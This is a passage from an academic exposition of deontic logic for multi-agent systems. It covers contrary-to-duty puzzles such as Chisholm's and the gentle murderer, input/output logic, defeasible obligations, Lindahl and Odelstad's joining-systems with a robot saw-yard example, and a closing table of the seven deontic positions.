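| Two-place: "given A, ought B" | $\text{Shall}(B \mid A)$ | only if A is settled | yes |
| Defeasible: "if A, then normally ought B" | varies | yes, unless something defeats it | varies |

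Representing a norm as a pair, with an "if" part and a "then" part, is a response to Jørgensen's dilemma. "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it seems unable to serve as a premise in an argument, and the same goes for norms in general. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's *input/output logic* therefore gives norms no truth value. It takes facts as input and produces obligations as output, and only the resulting statement, that John ought to leave according to these norms, is true or false. In the simplest version, described in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017), the logic collects everything that follows from the facts, finds the norms whose "if" part is in that collection, and takes everything that follows from their "then" parts.

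Odelstad and Boman's norms work in much the same way, and input/output logic closely matches the algebra behind them. Because their grounds are purely descriptive, a duty cannot by itself trigger another norm. A DALMAS therefore has factual detachment but not deontic detachment.

An example that Makinson discusses shows the advantage of factual detachment. John owes Peter $1,000 and ought to pay him, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. Deontic detachment would oblige Peter to write the receipt before John had paid anything. With factual detachment, Peter's duty begins when John pays, which is what we want when the duties belong to different agents.

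The other example has a single agent, an author formatting a manuscript. If the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, the type ought to be 12 points, and if the type is 12 points, the reference list ought to be in 10-point type. Once the author has set the text area to that size, they would like to infer both duties at once. In a DALMAS, the duty about the reference list would arise only after the author had set the type to 12 points.

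### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that seem consistent and independent of one another:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a *contrary-to-duty* norm, which applies only when someone fails in another duty. Let $g$ be "Jones goes" and $t$ be "Jones tells them". The wording suggests the wide reading for sentence 2 and the narrow reading for sentence 3:

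$$\text{Shall } g, \qquad \text{Shall}(g \rightarrow t), \qquad \neg g \rightarrow \text{Shall } \neg t, \qquad \neg g.$$

Kanger's postulates now produce a contradiction. The first two formulas combine into $\text{Shall}(g \land (g \rightarrow t))$ by postulate 2, which gives $\text{Shall } t$ by postulate 1. The last two formulas give $\text{Shall } \neg t$. Postulate 3 does not allow both.

Reading both conditionals the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. If both are wide, sentence 3 becomes $\text{Shall}(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, which follows from $\text{Shall } g$ alone. If both are narrow, sentence 2 becomes $g \rightarrow \text{Shall } t$, which is true simply because Jones does not go. The same reasoning would make it true that if Jones goes, he ought to rob his neighbours.

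Norms in a DALMAS are narrow conditionals, but they are not redundant in this way because they cover every state. Jones's staying at home today does not determine what he ought to do in states where he goes. Pigozzi and van der Torre get the same effect by putting "necessarily" in front of both narrow conditionals, which makes the four sentences consistent and independent.

Together, $\text{Shall } g$ and $\text{Shall } \neg t$ still give $\text{Shall}(g \land \neg t)$, so Jones ought to turn up unannounced. Logicians call this the *pragmatic oddity*. In another version, someone ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

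The two-place reading avoids both the contradiction and the oddity. Bengt Hansson in 1969, and later David Lewis, read obligations off a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse. $\text{Shall}(B \mid A)$ is true if B holds in all the best worlds in which A holds. This ranking fits Chisholm's sentences:

$$\text{goes, tells} \;>\; \text{goes, does not tell} \;>\; \text{stays, does not tell} \;>\; \text{stays, tells}.$$

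In the best world overall, Jones goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays, he does not tell them. All three norms are therefore true, whatever Jones actually does.

For the same reason, we cannot conclude from the fact that Jones is not going that he ought not to tell them. An unconditional duty depends on the best worlds overall, and in those he tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* asks what use such a conditional has if its "ought" never detaches. Defenders of the two-place reading often reply that the "ought" does detach once the condition is settled, for instance when it is too late for Jones to go.

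In input/output logic, the norms are $(\top, g)$, $(g, t)$ and $(\neg g, \neg t)$, and the input is $\neg g$. The simplest procedure yields $g$ and $\neg t$, which is the pragmatic oddity again. If we add deontic detachment, $g$ becomes an input alongside $\neg g$, and everything follows. Makinson and van der Torre avoid this by discarding just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. We need to discard only $(\top, g)$ here, and the remaining norms yield the answer most people expect, that Jones ought not to tell them. But the output no longer includes his duty to go, so we cannot tell from it that he is breaking one. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the *drowning problem*. A program would have to find the breach by checking the facts against the original list of norms.

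Defeasible rules give the same answer. In a system by the philosopher Daniel Bonevac, factual detachment takes precedence when the two kinds of detachment clash, so the only conclusion about telling is that Jones ought not to tell. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which uses a form of logic programming, also avoids the puzzle by writing norms as constraints that can give way. One objection to Bonevac's solution, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it may be unable to distinguish defeating a duty from violating it. If Jones stays at home, he still has his duty to help and is breaking it.

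Thomason argues that the puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how an unconditional "ought" depends on context and how to formalise a conditional "ought".

### The gentle murderer

In 1984, James Forrester published a shorter puzzle that is harder to resolve. It has three premises: Smith must not kill Jones; if Smith does kill Jones, he must do it gently; and Smith kills Jones.

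Let $k$ be "Smith kills Jones" and $m$ be "Smith kills Jones gently". On the narrow reading, the second and third sentences give $\text{Shall } m$. Killing gently is still killing, so postulate 1 gives $\text{Shall } k$, which contradicts $\text{Shall } \neg k$. Adding "necessarily" does not help, because the conditional still detaches. Writing the norms as $\text{Shall Do}(x, \neg k)$ and $\text{Shall Do}(x, m)$ does not help either. Whatever an agent sees to is true, so these again imply $\text{Shall } \neg k$ and $\text{Shall } k$.

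The wide reading, $\text{Shall}(k \rightarrow m)$, is consistent but uninformative, because it follows from the ban on killing, as does the rule that if Smith kills Jones, he must do it brutally. The two-place reading again works best. If not killing ranks above killing gently, and killing gently ranks above killing brutally, both norms are true and there is no unconditional duty to kill anyone.

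Forrester's puzzle is also an argument against unrestricted factual detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who will kill his mother but could still refrain. Under unrestricted detachment, the mere fact that he will kill her gives him a duty to kill her gently, although he can and should avoid killing her at all.

### What changes when the consequence concerns the next state

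The one-step gap between ground and consequence in a DALMAS removes some of the contradictions, but not all.

It works best when the second duty comes after the breach. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday. If you keep the promise, you ought not to apologise, and if you break it, you ought to. The grounds of these two norms, "the promise was kept" and "the promise was broken", are never true together, so the norms cannot require you both to apologise and not to apologise. Agents in a DALMAS cannot break its norms, so the second norm matters only if the breach already existed at the start, another agent brought it about, or the designer left it permissible.

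Chisholm's own example does not fit this pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people usually phone before they set out. When Jones has to decide whether to phone, "Jones goes" describes a later state, so it cannot be a ground. The designer could add "Jones intends to go" to the state, but the rule would then be about his intentions.

Some cases have no time order. In 1996, Prakken and Sergot discussed rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no dog. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. Logics that solve the promise case by dating the obligations still make these rules inconsistent when there is a dog.

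Written for a DALMAS, the rules require T7 for "there is a dog" in every state, T7 for "there is a sign" if there is no dog now, and T5 for "there is a sign" if there is a dog now. Suppose there is a dog and no sign. The next state must then contain a sign and no dog. That is no longer a contradiction, but it is odd, because the sign would warn of a dog that has gone. It may also be impossible. If the agent can do only one thing per turn, its acts turn out as follows:

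| Act | Next state | Norm that prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| remove the dog | no dog, no sign | there must be a sign |
| put up a sign | dog, sign | there must be no dog |
| pass | dog, no sign | both |

Every act is prohibited. If the sign had already been up, the agent could have removed the dog on this turn and the sign on the next.

Another of Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules, that there must be no fence but if there is one, it must be white, remains contradictory. If there is a fence now, the next state must contain both no fence and a white fence, which is impossible.

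Forrester's gentle murder cannot be written in this form. Smith's killing Jones and his doing it gently are one act, so the state before that act cannot include the killing. Prakken and Sergot make the same point against attempts to solve the puzzle by separating times. A designer could prohibit next states in which Smith has killed Jones brutally, but the ban on killing already prohibits those states.

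The dog and fence rules go wrong because the duty for the good case and the duty for the second-best case apply together. A designer can prevent this by stating their grounds more carefully. If there is a fence and the agent can remove it, the next state must have no fence; if the agent cannot remove it, the next state must have a white one. These grounds are never true together. Defenders of the two-place reading restrict factual detachment in the same way, so that the second-best duty applies only once the breach is settled. The drawback is that the state must now include what the agent can remove.

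### Strengthening the ground

If "A, so must B" holds on the narrow reading, so does "A and C, so must B", whatever C is, because A is true whenever A and C both are. Logicians call this *strengthening of the antecedent*; the antecedent here is the norm's ground. It is useful because a norm against entering an occupied square does not need to be repeated for rainy days. But it also means a norm has no exceptions unless they are part of its ground.

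Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher John Horty. It has three rules: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. With free strengthening, a guest served asparagus both must and must not eat with their fingers. Without any strengthening, that guest has no duty about the napkin. We want the napkin rule to still apply when asparagus is served, but not the rule against eating with fingers.

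In a DALMAS, the direct solution is to write each exception into the ground. Take the cottage rules again. Normally there must be no fence, but close to a cliff there must be one. Both are in Prakken and Sergot's example. Let us add a second exception, that an owner who keeps sheep may have a fence or not. A cottage by a cliff with sheep now falls under both exceptions, and the designer has to decide between them. Suppose the cliff wins:

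| Ground | Position for "there is a fence" | Conditions in the ground |
|---|---|---|
| cottage, no cliff, no sheep | T7: must see to it that there is none | 3 |
| cottage, cliff | T5: must see to it that there is one | 2 |
| cottage, sheep, no cliff | T1: free in every respect | 3 |

The three grounds contain eight conditions. If the exceptions could stay implicit, five would be enough: "cottage", "cottage, cliff" and "cottage, sheep". The extra three are all negative. Suppose a norm has $n$ exceptions, any of which can occur together, and the designer has put them in order of precedence. The general norm must exclude all $n$, and each exception must exclude those above it, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ negative conditions. That is three for two exceptions and 55 for ten. If a new exception goes at the top of the order, the designer must also edit every norm below it.

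Alternatively, the designer can keep the grounds short and add priorities, so that a stronger norm cancels a weaker one when they conflict. The designer still has to state the order of precedence, but only once. The drawback is that one can no longer tell from a norm alone whether it applies, because a stronger norm may cancel it.

Either way, someone has to decide which norms are exceptions. "Close to a cliff, there must be a fence" is an exception to the ban on fences, so an owner who follows it has done nothing wrong. "If there is a fence, it must be white" is a contrary-to-duty norm, and an owner with a white fence has still broken the ban. Under Parent's test, one norm overrides another if their requirements conflict and the first norm's condition is both more specific than the second's and compatible with what the second requires. The cliff norm passes because a place close to a cliff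 can have no fence. The white-fence norm fails because its condition, having a fence, is incompatible with the ban, and the rule that a killer must kill gently fails for the same reason.

In a DALMAS, the test must treat the ground and the requirement as if they concerned the same state. Otherwise, because "there is a fence now" is compatible with "there is no fence in the next state", a program would count the white-fence norm as an exception and suspend the duty to remove the fence.

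### Two uses of a ranking

Hansson's ranking of worlds and the preference structure of a DALMAS both pick out the best members of a restricted set. Hansson ranks worlds by how well they meet the norms, and this ranking defines what is obligatory. The preference structure, however, reflects only what the agent wants and does not affect what is obligatory.

Colour and Form shows why norms and an agent's preferences must stay apart. Chroma ranks changing colour highest in every situation. On Hansson's reading, this ranking means that Chroma ought to change colour even when the norm prohibits it. A designer can write norms into an agent's own preferences, but the design here keeps them separate.

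Pigozzi and van der Torre point out further differences between ranking states and deriving duties. We may prefer sunshine, but nobody has a duty to make the sun shine. In another example, a pupil's ranking from best to worst is a good grade without homework, a good grade with homework, a bad grade without homework, and a bad grade with homework. For either grade, the pupil would rather not do the homework, yet homework may cause good grades. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine what the pupil should do. In a DALMAS, the acts supply the missing causal information.

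### Normality as well as ideality

Hansson's definition has a difficulty with exceptions that Horty has raised for years. Suppose that you ought not to eat with your fingers, but that you ought to if you are served asparagus. In the best worlds, nobody eats with their fingers. If one of those worlds contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, where people do eat with their fingers. So none of the best worlds contains asparagus, and it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

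Parent's solution ranks worlds by *normality* and by *ideality*. The normality ranking depends on a list of statements about what is usually so, such as "normally there is no asparagus". A world is less normal the more of these statements it falsifies, and more specific statements count first. The ideality ranking depends on the norms. One world is at least as good as another if the other violates every norm that it violates. A norm does not count as violated when a more specific norm overrides it and the agent complies with the more specific norm. "Given A, ought B" is then true if, for some world among the most normal ones with A and B, no world among the most normal ones with A but not B is at least as good.

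With the three rules of etiquette, this gives the right results:

- You ought not to eat with your fingers. The most normal worlds contain no asparagus, and in those worlds using your fingers violates a norm.
- It does not follow that you ought not to be served asparagus. Someone who eats it with their fingers, napkin on lap, violates nothing, so that world is as good as any.
- Given asparagus, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, because no norm overrides that rule.
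- Given asparagus, it does not follow that you ought not to use your fingers.

The general ban on eating with fingers therefore still holds despite its exception for asparagus, and it does not lead to a ban on asparagus. Parent also proves that, when the list of normality statements is empty and obligation is defined as in Hansson, the system agrees exactly with a version of input/output logic in which each norm's ground excludes the grounds of the norms that override it. This result supports writing exceptions into the grounds, as the designer does for the cottage.

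The designer must also supply a coherent list of what is normal. Parent's guarantee that an overridden norm survives holds only if this list marks that norm's exceptions as abnormal. The system has no priorities between norms of different strength, and Parent names adding such priorities as the main extension still to make. Computation is also a difficulty, because even with Hansson's definition and no normality statements, deciding whether an obligation follows is in the class $\Pi_2^p$, which probably contains problems harder than any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

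### Letting later norms defeat earlier ones

Another way to settle conflicts between norms is to use the order in which people stated them. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, begin with the example of a sister who said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and has just said, "Help me cook these vegetables." Their calculus derives what she now wants from what she has said and when she said it.

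A duty implies more general duties, while a ban implies more specific bans. For example, a duty to wear a helmet implies a duty to wear head protection, and a ban on cooking implies a ban on cooking vegetables. When these inferences lead to a contradiction, the later statement overrides the earlier one. If the sister first prohibits cooking vegetables and then says that you must help cook vegetables, helping becomes a duty, but other ways of cooking vegetables remain prohibited. If she says the same things in the opposite order, the ban cancels the duty completely.

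Olson and colleagues prove results of this kind for each type of conflict they distinguish. They also argue that the familiar principle that the more specific norm wins is a "red herring". "You must cook" and "You must not cook vegetables" do not need this principle, though they seem to. They do not conflict, because you can cook something else.

The argument concerns how specific the behaviour is, but in the asparagus case both norms have the same behaviour and only the circumstances are more specific, so the calculus has to rely on the order of the norms. The exception holds if the host mentions asparagus after the general rule, but the general rule removes it if the host mentions asparagus first. That may be reasonable for one person whose wishes change, but not for a rulebook, where an exception should not depend on where it appears.

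With the calculus, old norms don't have to be edited whenever a new one is added, as they do in earlier methods, which Olson and colleagues consider a weakness of those methods. The calculus currently covers the norms of one source at a time and assumes that speakers are sincere and unambiguous. The 2024 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and the implementation of the calculus was still in progress.

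It also does not distinguish exceptions from breaches. "Do not kill", followed by "If you kill, you must kill gently", has the same form as a general ban followed by a more specific duty. The theorem for that case therefore implies that gentle killing is no longer prohibited when someone kills. Parent's third condition exists to prevent this result.

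## Combining norms into one system

Suppose a robot runs the saw in a timber yard, and one norm on its list is that if a person is in the yard, the robot may not start the saw. If a child walks in, the norm should apply, but a program that searches the list for a norm about children will not find one. The program also needs the information that every child is a person, and a rule for using that information.

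A list of norms becomes a normative system only with an account of what follows from it. Without one, a designer cannot tell whether two differently worded lists are equivalent, or whether deleting a norm changes anything. Lindahl and Odelstad (2013) give an algebraic account in *The theory of joining-systems*, their chapter of Gabbay and colleagues' handbook. They order grounds and consequences separately by implication, and treat norms as links from the first structure to the second.

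### Ordering the grounds and the consequences

We can combine conditions with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($'$), and these operations obey the laws of *Boolean algebra*, the algebra of ordinary logic. The algebra also contains a condition that always holds, $\top$, and one that never does, $\bot$. A *Boolean quasi-ordering* $\langle B, \land, ', R \rangle$ adds a relation $R$ to such an algebra, where $aRb$ means that $a$ implies $b$. Every condition implies itself, implications chain together, and $R$ must also meet four requirements:

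1. If $aRb$ and $aRc$, then $aR(b \land c)$. A condition that implies two others implies both together.
2. If $aRb$, then $b'Ra'$. Implications can be reversed by negating both sides.
3. $(a \land b)Ra$. A combination implies each of its parts.
4. Not $\top R \bot$. What always holds does not imply what never does.

The relation $R$ can include implications that do not follow from logical form alone. For example, the designer can include the implication from "a child is in the yard" to "a person is in the yard". The word "quasi" means that two different conditions may imply each other. For the waste collectors, "their blocks share nine squares" is true exactly when "they are the same collector" is true, but the two differ in meaning, so Lindahl and Odelstad treat them as separate conditions.

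In a *condition implication structure*, the elements of $B$ are conditions on agents, and $aRb$ means that $b$ holds of any agents of whom $a$ holds. Designers can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", but Odelstad notes that these cannot produce "grandfather of" from "father of" and "mother of", so a designer who needs that condition has to add it separately.

A *joining-system* is a triple $\langle \mathcal{B}_1, \mathcal{B}_2, J \rangle$. For a normative system, $\mathcal{B}_1$ is a condition implication structure of grounds, $\mathcal{B}_2$ is one of consequences, and $J$ is the set of norms, each a pair $\langle a, x \rangle$ with $a$ from the first and $x$ from the second. The set $J$ must satisfy three closure conditions:

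1. If $\langle a, x \rangle$ is in $J$, $b$ implies $a$, and $x$ implies $y$, then $\langle b, y \rangle$ is in $J$. If the robot may not start the saw when a person is in the yard, it may not start it when a child is.
2. If $\langle a, x \rangle$ and $\langle b, x \rangle$ are in $J$, then so is $\langle a \lor b, x \rangle$. If the robot may not start the saw in the dark, and may not start it with a broken guard, then it may not start it when it is dark or the guard is broken.
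3. If $\langle a, x \rangle$ and $\langle a, y \rangle$ are in $J$, then so is $\langle a, x \land y \rangle$. If a broken guard means that the robot may not start the saw, and also that it must have the warning light on, then a broken guard has both consequences together.

Lindahl and Odelstad's own wording of the second and third conditions also covers infinitely many norms at once. It uses the *least upper bound* of the grounds, the strongest condition that all of them imply, instead of $a \lor b$. It uses the *greatest lower bound* of the consequences, the weakest condition that implies all of them, instead of $x \land y$.

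Adding the norms these conditions require until none is missing turns a list into the smallest joining-system that contains it. Every list has exactly one such system, because the norms shared by several joining-systems over the same two structures also form a joining-system.

### Minimal norms

One norm is at least as strong as another if its ground is at least as weak and its consequence at least as strong:

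$$\langle a, x \rangle \trianglelefteq \langle b, y \rangle \quad \text{if and only if} \quad b\,R_1\,a \text{ and } x\,R_2\,y.$$

A norm with ground $a$ and consequence $x$ is stronger than one with ground $b$ and consequence $y$ if $b$ implies $a$ and $x$ implies $y$. The stronger norm applies wherever the weaker one does and has at least the same effect there. Lindahl and Odelstad call it "narrower" because it fits inside the other in the chain from $b$ to $a$ to $x$ to $y$. A norm is *minimal* if the system contains no strictly stronger one. They prove that a norm is minimal exactly when it has the weakest ground for its consequence and the strongest consequence for its ground.

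Here are six norms for the timber yard. "May not start the saw" means T4, T6 or T7 for "the saw is running", and "must have the saw off" means T7.

| Norm | Ground | Consequence | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a person is in the yard | may not start the saw | minimal |
| B | a child is in the yard | must have the saw off | minimal |
| C | a person is in the yard, and everyone there has protective gear | may not start the saw | A |
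| D | a child is in the yard | may not start the saw | A, and also B |
| E | a child is in the yard, and it is dark | must have the saw off | B |
| F | a child is in the yard, and everyone there has protective gear | may not start the saw | A, and also B |

Norms C to F all follow by the first closure condition. Neither A nor B follows from the other, because A has the weaker ground and B the stronger consequence. Combining A and B gives nothing stronger either. Joining them with "and" gives B, because "a person and a child are in the yard" amounts to "a child is in the yard", and the two consequences together amount to having the saw off. Similarly, joining the two grounds with "or" gives A.

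The example also illustrates the theorem that one minimal norm has a stronger ground than another exactly when it also has a stronger consequence. A designer can use this as a check. If two supposedly minimal norms have grounds of different strength but the same consequence, the one with the stronger ground is redundant.

Some pairs of norms produce further minimal norms when combined. Suppose the system contains norm A and the unrelated norm that if the guard is broken, the robot must have the warning light on. Together they imply that if a person is in the yard and the guard is broken, both consequences hold. This combined norm does not follow from either norm alone, so it counts as minimal too. So does the norm that if a person is in the yard or the guard is broken, at least one of the two consequences holds.

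There is one minimal norm for each distinct way of combining the original norms with "and" and "or". Excluding trivial norms (those with an impossible ground or an empty consequence), two unrelated norms give four minimal norms, three give 18, and four give 166. Listing the minimal norms is therefore not always the shortest way to state a system. Odelstad's remedy is a *base*, a selection of minimal norms from which the rest follow by the closure conditions. In this example, the base consists of the two original norms.

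A system satisfies *connectivity* if every norm in it follows from some minimal norm. This can fail when norms get stronger without end. Suppose the vocabulary contains "a person is nearer than $r$ metres" for every distance $r$ except exactly five, and for each $r$ below five, a norm requires the robot to slow down when that condition holds. Each of these norms follows from another with a slightly larger $r$, so none is the strongest. Lindahl and Odelstad prove that connectivity holds whenever both structures are *complete*, meaning that every set of conditions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Every finite vocabulary is complete.

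### Comparing and changing systems

With connectivity, the minimal norms determine the whole system, so two systems can be compared by their minimal norms alone. Sun (2013), in *Proof Theory, Semantics and Algebra for Normative Systems*, calls these norms the *core* and shows that two finite systems over the same grounds and consequences are identical exactly when their cores are identical.

Sun also defines when one system is *harsher* than another. Each minimal norm of the harsher system must be at least as strong as some minimal norm of the other, and each minimal norm of the other must follow from one in the harsher system. A yard with the single norm "if a person is in the yard, the robot must have the saw off" is harsher than the yard with A and B, since A and B both follow from it. The harsher system always contains every norm of the milder one. The name fits only when norms impose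 duties, as Sun's do. In Lindahl and Odelstad's systems, a consequence can also be a permission, so adding permissions would make a system "harsher" by this definition.

Sun uses *isomorphism* to compare systems about different subjects. Two systems are isomorphic, or have the same structure, if we can translate the grounds and consequences of one into those of the other, one for one, so that "and", "or", "not" and the core all match. For example, rules for a saw and rules for a drill could be isomorphic.

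The minimal norms are also the ones to change. Suppose the yard's owner decides that people in protective gear are no reason to keep the saw off, and deletes norm C. The deletion has no effect, because C still follows from A. As Odelstad points out, any change to such a system changes at least one minimal norm. To remove C, the owner has to narrow the ground of A to "someone in the yard has no protective gear". This removes C but not F, which also follows from B. By the second closure condition, the new minimal norm is that the robot may not start the saw if a child is in the yard or someone there has no protective gear. The owner did not write that norm, but it is the one to read to check whether the change had the intended effect.

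Lindahl and Odelstad work through a harder case from property law. Someone sells another person's goods without the owner's consent, and the question is when the seller and when the buyer has a duty to deliver the goods to the owner. The first change to the norms produces an unsatisfactory system, and further changes produce two systems that again meet the requirements.

In input/output logic, Stolpe has proposed a general recipe for deleting a norm, which Parent and van der Torre describe in Gabbay and colleagues. The recipe is to take everything that follows from the list, find all the largest subsets from which the unwanted norm does not follow, and keep only what those subsets have in common. Putting the deleted norm back restores any lost norm with the same ground, but not necessarily those with a weaker ground. Deleting C this way and then putting it back could therefore still leave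 A missing, so the order in which people delete and restore norms can matter.

Odelstad suggests that a group of cooperating agents could revise its own norms. With a fixed vocabulary of grounds and consequences, it could try different sets of minimal norms and keep the set under which the group does best.

### Words that stand between facts and duties

Many legal terms, of which "owner" is the standard example, link conditions to legal effects rather than simply describing something or stating a duty. Suppose the law recognises five ways of acquiring a thing, such as buying and inheriting it, and attaches six legal effects to having acquired it, such as a right to damages from anyone who carelessly breaks it. Linking each way to each effect directly takes $5 \times 6 = 30$ norms. Using the term "owner" reduces this to eleven, with five norms for who is an owner and six for what follows from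 being one. A sixth way of acquiring things would then need one new norm instead of six.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross and the Swedish philosopher Anders Wedberg both made this argument in 1951, possibly independently. Ross concluded that "ownership" is "a word without any semantic reference whatever" and serves only to present the rules. Wedberg, more cautiously, thought one could define ownership by its grounds, define it by its consequences, or leave it undefined and use it as a "vehicle of inference" from facts to legal effects. He saw no reason why every expression in a meaningful body of rules should have a meaning of its own.

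The saving in norms does not by itself show that we need the word. With "or" and "and", a single norm can replace all thirty:

$$F_1 \lor F_2 \lor \dots \lor F_5 \;\rightarrow\; C_1 \land C_2 \land \dots \land C_6.$$

Any system that contains the thirty norms also contains this one, by the second and third closure conditions. This norm is stronger than each of the thirty, so one might hope to eliminate "owner".

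Lindahl and Odelstad do not decide whether that is possible in principle, but they place such words in a third structure between the facts and the deontic positions. They call a concept $m$ in this structure an *intervenient* between a ground $a$ and a consequence $x$ if $a$ is the weakest ground for $m$ and $x$ is the strongest consequence of $m$. For "owner", $a$ is the left side of the formula above and $x$ is the right side. On this account, the rules that contain the word are meaningful and the word has a purpose in them, even if it has no meaning apart from them.

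As a result, a concept changes when the rules around it change. If a legislature adds a new way of acquiring property, the law has, strictly speaking, a different concept of ownership. According to Lindahl and Odelstad, we still use one word for the concepts of different legal systems because those concepts share a history and serve similar social purposes.

They also describe two obstacles to eliminating intermediate concepts. Real legal concepts form networks, in which one intermediate concept is a ground for the next. Many concepts are also *open*, because the law does not fully specify their grounds or their consequences. Their example of an open concept is the Swedish concept of a relationship similar to being married. They list eleven criteria, among them living together, having children together and sharing finances. The concept applies if a couple meets all eleven and does not apply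 if the couple meets none. Eleven yes-or-no criteria have 2,048 combinations, so these two rules leave 2,046 for the courts to decide. Someone who tried to replace the concept with direct norms would have to decide all of these in advance.

The grounds in a DALMAS must be definitely true or false in every state, so either the designer or some procedure in the system must settle the cases that a concept leaves unclear.

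Another difficulty arises when a consequence has its own condition. Adult citizens may vote but children may not, so "may vote" does not follow from "citizen" alone. Odelstad moves the extra condition into the consequence, so that being a citizen implies being either not an adult or entitled to vote. This is logically equivalent to the rule that adult citizens may vote, but the new consequence mixes a fact with an entitlement, so it does not fit a structure that contains only deontic consequences. A designer who wants to keep the structures separate has to put "adult" in the ground with "citizen".

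### The match with input/output logic

Input/output logic has rules for deriving new norms from given ones. Odelstad had noticed by 2009 that four of these rules correspond to the closure conditions of a joining-system:

| Derivation rule | From | To | In a joining-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| strengthening the input | $(a, x)$, where $b$ implies $a$ | $(b, x)$ | first condition |
| weakening the output | $(a, x)$, where $x$ implies $y$ | $(a, y)$ | first condition |
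| conjunction of output | $(a, x)$ and $(a, y)$ | $(a, x \land y)$ | third condition |
| disjunction of input | $(a, x)$ and $(b, x)$ | $(a \lor b, x)$ | second condition |
| cumulative transitivity | $(a, x)$ and $(a \land x, y)$ | $(a, y)$ | a fourth condition, which Sun adds |

Sun proved a theorem that makes the resemblance precise. Treating logically equivalent formulas as one element makes the formulas a Boolean algebra. For any set of norms $G$, three statements are then equivalent: the rules derive $(a, x)$ from $G$; $(a, x)$ belongs to the smallest joining-system that contains $G$; and $x$ is in the output of $G$ when the input is $a$. The 2013 paper proves this for the first three rules in the table and for the first four. An extended version with the same title also covers the two systems that have cumulative transitivity. Lindahl and Odelstad's own joining-systems are closest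 to the logic with the first four rules, which Makinson and van der Torre call *basic output*.

The extra rule for disjunctions matters only when information is missing. If the robot knows that it is dark or the guard is broken, but not which, it needs the rule to conclude that it may not start the saw. An agent in a DALMAS always knows which of the two is true, so the norm for that case applies directly.

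Cumulative transitivity is a form of deontic detachment. A DALMAS lacks deontic detachment because the grounds of its norms are purely descriptive. In $(a \land x, y)$, the consequence $x$ of one norm appears in the ground of another. Sun can allow this because both sides of a norm use the same descriptive language, and the "ought" comes from the norm itself.

Sun's extended version also builds joining-systems on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The three-way equivalence holds for three of the four intuitionistic systems. For the fourth, which has all five rules, it is an open problem whether the rules derive everything in the output.

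### Conflicts and prohibitions

The closure conditions do not determine which norm takes precedence in a conflict. Suppose another norm requires the robot to have the saw running if the conveyor is jammed. When a child is in the yard and the conveyor is jammed, the robot must have the saw both on and off. The first and third closure conditions then produce a norm from "child in the yard, conveyor jammed" to $\bot$. Since $\bot$ implies every consequence, the first condition attaches every deontic position to that ground.

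This at least lets the designer test for conflict by looking for a norm that leads from a possible ground to $\bot$. The waste collectors' rules fail this test. Repairing the conflict requires additions such as priorities between norms or exceptions written into the grounds. Sun's theorems do not cover the versions of input/output logic that discard norms to restore consistency.

Odelstad and Boman also left open whether the minimal norms are enough to determine which acts are prohibited. Under their definition of a prohibited act, which uses only elementary norms, they are not. Suppose the yard has just two norms. When a child is in the yard, one requires the robot to have the saw off and the other requires it to have the warning light on. By the third closure condition, the system also contains a norm with both consequences together. That norm is stronger than either of the two, so it is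 the only minimal one apart from the trivial ones. But it is not elementary, because its consequence combines two positions. A program that considers only norms that are both minimal and elementary finds none that apply here, so it lets the robot run the saw with the light off.

The program can avoid this by reading every elementary norm in the system, minimal or not, or by splitting combined consequences into their parts. Odelstad and Boman point towards the second solution when they note that two positions joined with "and" prohibit whatever either one prohibits, while two positions joined with "or" prohibit what both prohibit. They do not establish whether every prohibition that follows from a combined consequence also follows from some elementary norm.

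## Working out which acts are prohibited

Odelstad and Boman determine which acts the norms of a DALMAS prohibit by looking one step ahead. They compare the present state with the state each act would produce, and count the act as prohibited if the agent's deontic position rules out that change.

In a situation $\langle \omega, s \rangle$, the procedure runs as follows:

1. List the acts that $\omega$ can perform in $s$.
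2. Go through the norms. For each one, try every choice of agents for its variables, and check whether the ground holds of them in $s$.
3. Where the ground holds, read off the consequence: $\omega$ has position $T_i$ with regard to some state of affairs $d$.
4. For each act $a$ on the list, work out the next state, $a(\omega, s)$, and check whether $d$ is true in it.
5. Strike out $a$ if $T_i$ prohibits what $a$ does to $d$.

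The acts left on the list are the permissible set. The order in which the norms are applied doesn't matter, because a norm can only remove acts.

### The seven stipulations

In one step, $d$ can stay true, become true, become false or stay false. Odelstad and Boman stipulate which of these four transition types each position prohibits, marked × here:

| Position | $d$ stays true | $d$ becomes true | $d$ becomes false | $d$ stays false | If $d$ is "the fence is up", the agent may not |
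|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | | | | | (no restriction) |
| T2 | | | × | | take down a fence |
| T3 | × | | | × | leave things as they are |
| T4 | | × | | | put up a fence |
| T5 | | | × | × | end the step without a fence |
| T6 | | × | × | | put up a fence or take one down |
| T7 | × | × | | | end the step with a fence |

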